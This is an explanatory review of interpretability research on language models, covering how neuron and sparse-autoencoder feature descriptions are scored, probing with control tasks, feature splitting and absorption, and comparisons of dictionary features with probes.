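Researchers call the highest-ranked passages top-activating examples. Templeton and colleagues illustrated each Claude 3 Sonnet feature they discussed with examples from the 20 texts that activated it most. Essentially all of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations were on references to the bridge.

People cannot read examples for millions of features, so language models now write most descriptions. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) summarizes a pipeline that Choi and colleagues built in 2024 to describe the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The pipeline generates several candidate descriptions from the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. A model called the simulator uses each description to predict the neuron's activation at each token, and more accurate predictions give the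 description a higher score. The resulting descriptions score higher on automated metrics than those written by people.

Pipelines usually generate one description per unit. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that this leads to vague generalizations when a neuron responds to several distinct patterns. *DUNE* (2026) gives examples from Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model. One neuron responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and another responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages. A phrase broad enough to cover everything that activates the second neuron, such as "technical text", would also cover a lot of text that doesn't activate it.

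### Scoring a description

A description of a feature is a hypothesis about when the feature fires. Researchers test it by having a judge, usually another language model, use only the description to predict the feature's activations on new text.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tested descriptions of neurons in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 read text that activated a neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, and wrote a description of what the neuron responds to. It then used the description to guess the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. The description's score was the correlation between the guesses and the true activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

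Correlation gives most of the weight to strong activations. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. A simulator that predicts only the strong activation, with values of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, gets a correlation of 0.97. One that predicts only the weak activation, with values of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, gets 0. A description can therefore score well while leaving out a second kind of input that activates the neuron more weakly. Doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged, so a high score does not show that the description predicts the size of the activations.

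In detection, the judge decides only whether the feature fires on an example. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies this test to a transformer designed so that few of its neurons are active at once. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, GPT-4o-mini described the top-activating contexts and then classified 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron. The average accuracy was 0.866, 43% higher than for an ordinary transformer with a similar loss. This implies that the ordinary transformer scored about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

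The experimenters drew the 10 active examples in proportion to activation strength, so this test also gives little weight to weak activations. The examples where the feature is inactive can be too easy to identify. If someone described the Golden Gate Bridge feature as "California", they would wrongly predict that it fires on passages about Californian farming or state taxes, but the description would still do well against random passages because few of them mention California.

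Researchers can also write new text that should activate the feature if the description is right. Templeton and colleagues tried the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and in each case the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. Another feature fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose, which ruled out "typos" as a name. It also fired on division by zero, which ruled out "typos in code". They concluded that the feature responds to a broad variety of errors in code, without claiming that it responds to all of them.

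Tests like these can distinguish between descriptions that fit the top-activating examples equally well. But they cover only the triggers someone thought of, so they can't rule out others. Templeton and colleagues also had trouble measuring sensitivity, or how reliably a feature fires on text that matches its description. An unbiased sample of text about a concept is hard to generate, and a feature may respond to something narrower than its description suggests.

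### Early results

In the first large studies, neurons looked like a poor unit of analysis. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

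Dictionary features did much better. For four features in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations each by how well the text matched the feature's name. The texts with strong activations all matched closely. The researchers had chosen these four because they were easy to interpret, but they also compared 100 random dictionary features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus described each one and predicted its activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the dictionary features. The researchers also examined 50 of each themselves and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

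*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) says that automated scores of this kind were a large part of why researchers replaced neurons with learned dictionaries.

### The BERT illusion

Top-activating examples can suggest a clear meaning that disappears on different text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes unit 221 in BERT's last layer, which seemed to stand for a single, easily named concept in each dataset, but a different one in each. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, and the top passages from novels described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

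To see how common this was, the researchers collected sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Some sets contained the top-activating sentences for a unit, others contained the top-activating sentences for a random direction, and the rest contained random sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| What the ten sentences had in common | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
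|---|---|---|---|
| Activated the same unit most | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Reached furthest along the same random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Nothing, chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions appeared just as meaningful as BERT's own units. The patterns also varied between datasets, and each unit showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how sentences are arranged in activation space. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along a direction are often neighbors and share a theme, whether or not the direction means anything. Each of the four datasets also occupies its own region, and a simple linear classifier could tell them apart, so changing the dataset changes which neighbors lie furthest along a direction. The annotators contributed too, with one finding an average of 0.56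 patterns per direction and another finding 1.6.

Some directions did have a stable relation to words. The researchers divided each dataset's sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of unit–word pairs within a single dataset, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but chance would almost never produce such agreement. So a unit can have a consistent meaning that its top ten sentences do not reveal, because those sentences may share a more noticeable theme.

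The units in this experiment are the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer computes for a marker at the start of each sentence. They are not hidden units of an MLP, and there was little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on top-activating examples from one dataset than against the idea that MLP neurons are meaningful.

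### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups reexamined MLP neurons with newer models and better tools. The neurons in most current language models are gated. From the incoming vector x, a gated neuron computes

a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that is close to zero when its input is strongly negative. The first factor therefore acts as a gate, while the second determines the sign. The MLP multiplies the activation a by a fixed output vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Because a gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, researchers often describe its two signs, or poles, separately.

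In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. Its MLP layers are divided into many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero at every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

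AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge that saw only the description could predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy against random text. When a neuron was ablated, simulating its strong activations token by token undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. This is a more demanding test than correlation because it depends on what the activations do in the model. Text written from the descriptions also made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

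Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused a neuron to fire and which later ones it affected, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance, but others were genuinely polysemantic. One neuron mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare tornado mode.

The sparsity figure comes from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and omits its shared expert, which processes every token and which the researchers left untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when this expert's neurons are included. inneratom-ai also measures how many neurons 23 models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the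 number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear description, an explanation that listed all the neurons needed for a single prediction would be far too long to read.

Routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons responded to few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sent them. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router gave almost the same selectivity. Much of the selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens rather than from the neurons, although it is unclear whether the same holds for the model Goodfire studied.

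### What 95% accuracy means for a rare feature

A test against random text can hide how often a description fits passages in which the feature is silent. Suppose a feature fires in 1 of every 1,000 passages. Assume that its description has a sensitivity of 95%, so it fits 95% of the passages in which the feature fires, and a specificity of 95%, so it correctly excludes 95% of the others. In a collection of 100,000 passages, the results would be:

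| | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Description fits | 95 | 4,995 |
| Description does not fit | 5 | 94,905 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

The description flags 5,090 passages and is right about 95 of them, or roughly 2%. In general, for a feature that fires in a fraction *p* of passages,

share of flagged passages in which the feature fires = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

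If half of the passages in a test activate the feature, as in the protocol of *Sparse Transformer*, *p* is 0.5, and about 95% of the passages the judge flags using the same description do activate the feature. In the realistic collection, the judge flags about 50 times as many passages as actually activate the feature. Either the description is much too broad or the judge applies it too loosely.

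Accuracy on a balanced test is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it does not show which kind of error the description makes. A sensitivity of 90.1% and a specificity of 99.9% would also average 95%, but the description would be correct for 47% of the passages it flagged in the realistic collection. When a feature is rare, small differences in specificity greatly change that share, and measuring them takes thousands of passages on which the feature is silent, or else deliberately chosen near misses.

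### Why unrelated inputs might share a neuron

Cammarata offers an explanation of polysemantic neurons that competes with superposition. On the superposition account, a network packs unrelated features together because it has too few neurons, so the combination in any one neuron is nearly arbitrary. Cammarata argues that most combinations instead come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new triggers during training by extending old ones. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last triggers would think them unrelated.

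Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles mainly do one job, often with minor extensions of it. Around 7% do two related jobs, and the remaining 2% to 4% or so are still unexplained. Sometimes a neuron only appears to do unrelated jobs because of the tool used to study it. A neuron for the Titanic also seemed to fire in unrelated cases, but in many of them it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

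Cammarata also retrained the image classifier InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things.

The essay, published in October 2026, divided researchers. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internals. It is also easy to invent a chain of associations between almost any two triggers after the fact. The evidence is more convincing when researchers can watch a neuron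 acquire the intermediate triggers in order during training, and Cammarata reports seeing this happen.

Even a confirmed history would not give the neuron a single meaning. If "iy" and "do it yourself" produce the same activation, later layers can distinguish them only by using other information. Recursive generalization would make the combination predictable, which would help a researcher name it, but the neuron would still respond to both.

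### Naming a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at a neuron's output instead of its triggers. Every time a neuron fires, it adds the same vector to the residual stream, and only the strength and sign vary. They interpret this vector with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which assigns each vocabulary token the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that token now or later. If a neuron's output vector lies close to the direction for "Paris", the neuron promotes "Paris" when its activation is positive.

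A description of what makes a neuron fire can leave out what the neuron does. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", but a researcher who looked only at the inputs, which have little in common, might well call it polysemantic. The automated description of when it activates, from the pipeline by Choi and colleagues, does not mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its stored output vector, and anyone who interpreted that vector without checking the sign would get the neuron's effect wrong.

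Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add, and found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The low figure is compatible with the high rates of polysemanticity in earlier studies because the two measure different things. A neuron can respond to many unrelated inputs and still make the same contribution each time.

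But the word "John" can refer to the software or the evangelist. The neuron makes a single contribution to the choice of the next token without representing any particular John. Whether that counts as one concept depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the words the model produces or what it represents about the world. A method based on vocabulary tokens is also less suited to neurons that mainly affect later computation in ways no single word describes.

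### Weak activations, unusual text and the limits of a concept

A feature's name fits its strong activations better than its weak ones. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires weakly for other monuments and San Francisco landmarks, and Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is relevant, or how central an example the input is. Weak activations might also come from interference between overlapping directions, flaws in the SAE or a slightly wrong name. If strength reflects confidence, a weak activation on another bridge signals a low-confidence and perhaps mistaken identification of the Golden Gate Bridge. The same activation is correct if strength reflects how similar the other bridge is to the Golden Gate Bridge.

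To measure how much the range of activations matters, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a judge could tell the examples of different features apart. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range.

Researchers who defend neurons reply that weak activations matter little to the model. Loss rose only slightly when Tigges and colleagues removed most of them, which supports this view, but an average over ordinary text could hide larger effects on rare inputs. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* tests descriptions on the top 100 inputs, on those ranked 100 to 500, and on a second dataset. This makes it harder for a description to succeed by covering only a neuron's top examples.

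The choice of text also matters because people want to understand language models partly to anticipate behavior that ordinary text does not bring out. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to the Goodfire studies, recommends that researchers test neuron descriptions on inputs such as gibberish, malicious prompts, system prompts, tokens that trigger strange behavior, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description that holds only on web pages and books could fail on the inputs that someone monitoring a model cares about.

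Researchers also have to decide when two triggers belong to the same concept. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate of 90% depends on this choice, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one concept. The choice also affects how to interpret a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape they share. If so, it has a single visual meaning, but neither "cat" nor "car" is the right name for it.

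Tigges and colleagues try to avoid this problem by classifying neurons according to their role in the network's computation and treating the similarity of the triggering texts as secondary. This lets them measure something instead of relying only on their own sense of what belongs together. They still have to choose how similar two patterns of connections must be to count as one mode.

### Neurons or dictionary features

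Templeton and colleagues checked whether their SAE features merely duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski did find many near-duplicates of neurons among the features of transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer. They counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder pointed in nearly the same directions as a single neuron's input and output vectors. In the late layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, neuron features made up 37.1% of the dictionary and 82.8% of all feature activations, but they were much rarer in early layers.

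A neuron feature typically fired about a third as often as the neuron it matched, on a subset of the same contexts. It behaves roughly like the neuron with its weak activations cut off. Some of the apparent advantage of dictionary features over neurons may therefore come from this cutoff, which researchers can apply to neurons directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski did so by keeping only the strongest neurons at each token and treating the two signs as separate features. They then compared neurons and transcoders on several tests:

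| Test | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Telling features apart by their strongest examples | About equal | About equal |
| Telling features apart by examples from the whole range | Worse | Better |
| Having a unit whose strongest example contains a given two-word phrase | Close to 0% of phrases | 75.6% of phrases |
| Reconstructing the MLP's output | Worse | Better |
| Preserving the model's predictions, after a small trained correction to the neurons | Better | Worse |

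The last two rows suggest that part of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting what the model does. The phrase test favors transcoders, and it also exposed a weakness in a common way of scoring features. The experimenters picked the unit that best separated texts with a phrase from texts without it. Even neurons separated them almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. But the neurons' strongest activations were almost never on the phrase, so they carried information about it while responding mainly to something else.

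Neurons in older and smaller models often remain hard to name. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examines a whole MLP layer of GPT-2, finds 27 neurons that can be interpreted individually, and classifies about 3,040 as entangled. Its author expects dictionary methods to be most useful for the entangled neurons. However, Arora and colleagues found that neurons gave as sparse a basis as SAEs for tracing computations. Shone and Dunlap have also begun to use neurons for safety work, such as detecting harmful text.

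The better unit of analysis may depend on the part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLPs do, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, neurons are the natural units inside an MLP, but finding directions in the residual stream, which has no neurons, still requires another method.

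Dictionaries may still separate meanings that MLP neurons combine. When Gemma 3 4B has to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 activate, none of them specific to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that combine two to four neurons and do fire specifically for red. One neuron's activations formed a distinct cluster when the transcoder feature was also active. They regard this as preliminary evidence that dictionaries can resolve real polysemanticity, but they are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

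## Comparing features with labelled concepts

Researchers can discover that a feature's name is wrong by examining the passages that activate it, but to find the cases the feature misses, they need texts already labelled for the concept. With these texts, they can check whether a particular feature is active wherever the concept is present, or use a probe to look for the concept in the whole activation.

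### How a probe is trained

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish happy tweets from others. The researcher runs the model on several hundred labelled tweets and saves the activation h at one layer, often at the last token. A linear probe then computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the tweet is happy. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the estimates fit the labels as well as possible. The researcher tests the probe on new tweets. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a random happy tweet a higher value than a random other tweet. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.

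A high score on new tweets meets Harding's information criterion but not the use criterion, because the direction w was fitted to the labels and the network's later layers might not use the information along it.

The probe may also learn the labels itself instead of detecting a concept the model already represents. If activations identify each word, a flexible probe with enough training data can memorize which words go with which label, even if the labels are arbitrary. High accuracy is then weak evidence about how the model organizes language.

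### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Because the tags were random, the probe could succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

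| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large one is nearly as accurate on meaningless tags. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may be more accurate on the first layer only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

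*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling language. A real tagger has to decide from context whether "love" is a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives "love" the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorization. The probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper explains the conflicting results by questioning an assumption behind control tasks, that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. That assumption fails if word identity is easy to read from the activation, because the activation then contributes to the success.

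A control is most useful when it tests for a shortcut the probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on states from the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching a state into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. Position alone cannot explain that advantage, but the comparison does not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

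### Precision and recall

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so it cannot have fitted them to a researcher's concept. If a feature still matches the concept, the match is better evidence about the activations than the success of a probe trained on labels. The match may still be partly due to fitting, because the researcher may have picked the best of many thousands of features.

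Let F be the set of examples on which a feature fires and A the set in which the concept is present. Then

precision = |A ∩ F| / |F| and recall = |A ∩ F| / |A|

where the bars count examples and A ∩ F contains those in both sets. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the concept's cases that the feature catches. Suppose 100 words in a list begin with S, and a feature fires on 80 words, 72 of which begin with S. Its precision is 72/80, or 0.9, and its recall is 72/100, or 0.72. The F1 score combines the two:

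F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which here gives 0.8. Top-activating examples reveal only precision, and only for strong activations. A feature could look perfect in every one of them while missing a quarter of the words it should catch.

### Feature splitting

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured both quantities on the task of naming a word's first letter, where the answers are indisputable and require no manual labelling. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model, a few solved examples followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. They then compared linear probes for the 26 letters with the dictionary features whose encoder weights were closest to the probes in direction. The features came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs.

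No SAE matched the probes. SAEs with few active features per token tended to have letter features with high precision and low recall, and SAEs with many active features showed the reverse.

One cause is feature splitting, in which a concept with one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower features in a larger one. A "math" feature, for example, may split into "algebra" and "geometry". One of the Gemma Scope SAEs had separate features for words beginning with "l" and with "L". To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained probes for each letter on only the best feature, then the best two, and so on. They counted a split if an additional feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

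Both L features are easy to name, and a researcher who wants the broader concept can combine them, so splitting need not mislead anyone. But the number of features an SAE learns for a concept depends partly on the SAE's size, not only on the network.

### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. A layer-3 SAE had a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for variants of "short" fired instead. The probe still detected the S in "short", and the model could spell the word.

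The "short" feature encoded the missing first-letter information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main S feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. When Chanin and colleagues ablated features one at a time on this word, the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the correct letter. The effect disappeared when they first removed the feature's component along the probe's direction.

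The sparsity rule explains why training produces this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions s and t of length 1, and the activation for "short" is s + t. An SAE with one feature for each direction has to activate both, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. If the second feature points along s + t instead, it can rebuild the activation by itself. Since s + t has length √2, the penalty is then about 1.41λ. The first feature still handles every other S word, with no added penalty. Absorption doesn't need an additional place in the dictionary, unlike the yellow feature in the color example.

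An SAE can use fewer active features in this way only when one concept implies another, as "short" implies an initial S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions and an SAE that could learn exactly four features. When the artificial features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only together with a second, more general one, the SAE's feature for the general one did not activate whenever both were present.

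Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and several they trained themselves on small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the main features do not activate at all and a single other feature clearly takes their place. It also cannot cover layers after the 17th, where attention has already moved the letter information to another token.

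Absorption complicates the third of Harding's criteria, misrepresentation. The S feature did not fire on "short", even though the activation carried the information that the word begins with S and the model used it. The error was in the dictionary, but someone who took the S feature to be the model's own representation of the letter might conclude that the model had failed to detect the word's first letter. A feature named "deception" could similarly miss a common kind of deception because that kind has its own feature.

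Newer designs reduce the problem. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) attach a small SAE to each general feature and run it only when that feature is active. A feature for dogs can stay active while a second one identifies the breed. On the first-letter test, this design showed less absorption than a standard top-k SAE, and absorption grew more slowly with dictionary size. Some faults remained, and Muchane and colleagues say it is unclear whether they are a fundamental limitation of dictionary learning.

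### Dictionary features against ordinary probes

A concept might be spread over several dictionary features, so a fairer test lets a probe combine them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did this for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

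One study tested whether adding SAE probes to the standard methods would help a practitioner. For each task, it selected the method that did best on validation data and scored that method on separate test data. This keeps SAEs from looking good merely because someone tried many and reported the one that did best by chance. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone.

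The researchers expected SAEs to help when data was poor, since a list of meaningful features should make it harder to learn a spurious pattern. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. Among eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and tested on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

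SAE probes also often performed worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The feature seems to represent an English expression more than a kind of room, a difference that labelled English texts alone would not reveal.

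Several features show how a good match with labels can mislead. One separated human writing from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on periods and other punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a period, and the human texts more often ended in a space. Another feature identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description, "names of researchers and scientific authors", was wrong.

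A feature can also score poorly because the labels are wrong. One feature that appeared to fire on ungrammatical text had an AUC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled for grammar, but many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels did look ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the feature agreed with the majority considerably more often than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels did.

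### Testing a feature's own description

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took their concepts from the dictionary itself. They sampled 500 automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope features for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o-mini wrote passages that contained each concept, as well as difficult negative examples that used a related word in a different sense. The test measures how well a feature detects the concept in its description, compared with methods that learn from 144 labelled examples.

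| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the average activations of the two classes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model whether the concept is present | 0.929 |
| Dictionary feature chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts, without the model's activations | 0.914 |
| Dictionary feature that has the description | 0.695 |

The fourth row suggests that most of the SAEs' apparent failure in the last row comes from how features are named. Using the labels to choose a feature closes about nine-tenths of the gap between the described feature and the linear probe. So for most concepts, the dictionary contained a feature that tracked the concept well, but the description was attached to a different one. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure at least partly to automatic descriptions, which tend to focus on single tokens and miss abstractions.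 *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that features also steer far better when researchers select and label them with supervision.

A classifier that uses word counts instead of activations scores within 0.003 of the best dictionary feature, which suggests that vocabulary alone is enough to identify many of the concepts in these generated passages. A good score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents anything more abstract than a set of words.

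### How far a feature separates concepts

Precision and recall treat a feature as either on or off. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, use activation strength as well. A unit that responds weakly to business news and strongly to sports news fires on both, but its value still tells them apart. For each unit they estimate the distribution of activations for each of *k* concepts and compute

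separability = √(JSD / log₂ *k*)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the uncertainty of all the distributions mixed together minus their average individual uncertainty. The score is 0 if a unit behaves identically for every concept and 1 if the distributions never overlap. These are the averages for Gemma-2-2B:

| Dataset | Model's own units | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
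| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |

Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech. The four lists had about 38% of their entries in common for the model's own units and about 18% for the features in the smaller SAE, so considerable overlap remained.

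Two choices favor the SAEs. The first is to use single coordinates of a layer's hidden state, which has no privileged basis, as the model's own units instead of MLP neurons. The second is to give a unit the maximum score of 1 if all its activations come from one concept. A feature that fires only for a single football club would count as perfectly separable on news topics, even though it misses nearly all sports news. Splitting a concept into narrower features can therefore raise the score, which may be part of why the larger dictionary does better. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) also criticizes such scores, but for depending on concept labels from outside the model, and proposes one that doesn't use them.

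### Poor dictionaries or unsuitable labels

When no dictionary feature matches a concept, the SAE may have failed to find a feature that the network has, or the network may not divide its inputs the way the labels do. To decide between these explanations, researchers need separate evidence of whether the network uses the labelled concept at that point in its computation.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) provides such evidence for one task in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Earlier research had identified the attention heads responsible and suggested that they track three attributes: the indirect object's name, the repeated name and the order in which the two names first appear.

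Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary from these attributes. The direction for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. Adding the overall average and one direction for each attribute gives a good approximation of an activation. Subtracting the direction for "Mary" and adding the one for another name also usually changed the model's prediction as if the prompt had contained the other name. A dictionary that can't be used to do the same fails to capture information that these edits show the model uses.

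The 2024 version of the paper concluded that SAEs trained in the original way fell short of the supervised dictionary, even when their training data contained only prompts for this task. In one attention head, both names mattered about equally to the output, but the SAEs learned features for the indirect objects and few for the repeated names. This happened because the directions for the indirect objects were slightly longer, and squared error is biased toward large components. When the researchers shortened those directions, the SAEs began to learn features for the repeated names.

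By the 2025 version, Makelov and colleagues had added top-k SAEs and gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Both kinds were competitive with the supervised dictionary when trained on the task's own prompts, even when an edit could remove only one feature and add only one. Much of the earlier failure was therefore due to the training method. However, the improvement was measured on a narrow task with rigid sentences, and the original kind of SAE did worse when trained on general text, which researchers normally use to train dictionaries for exploring a model.

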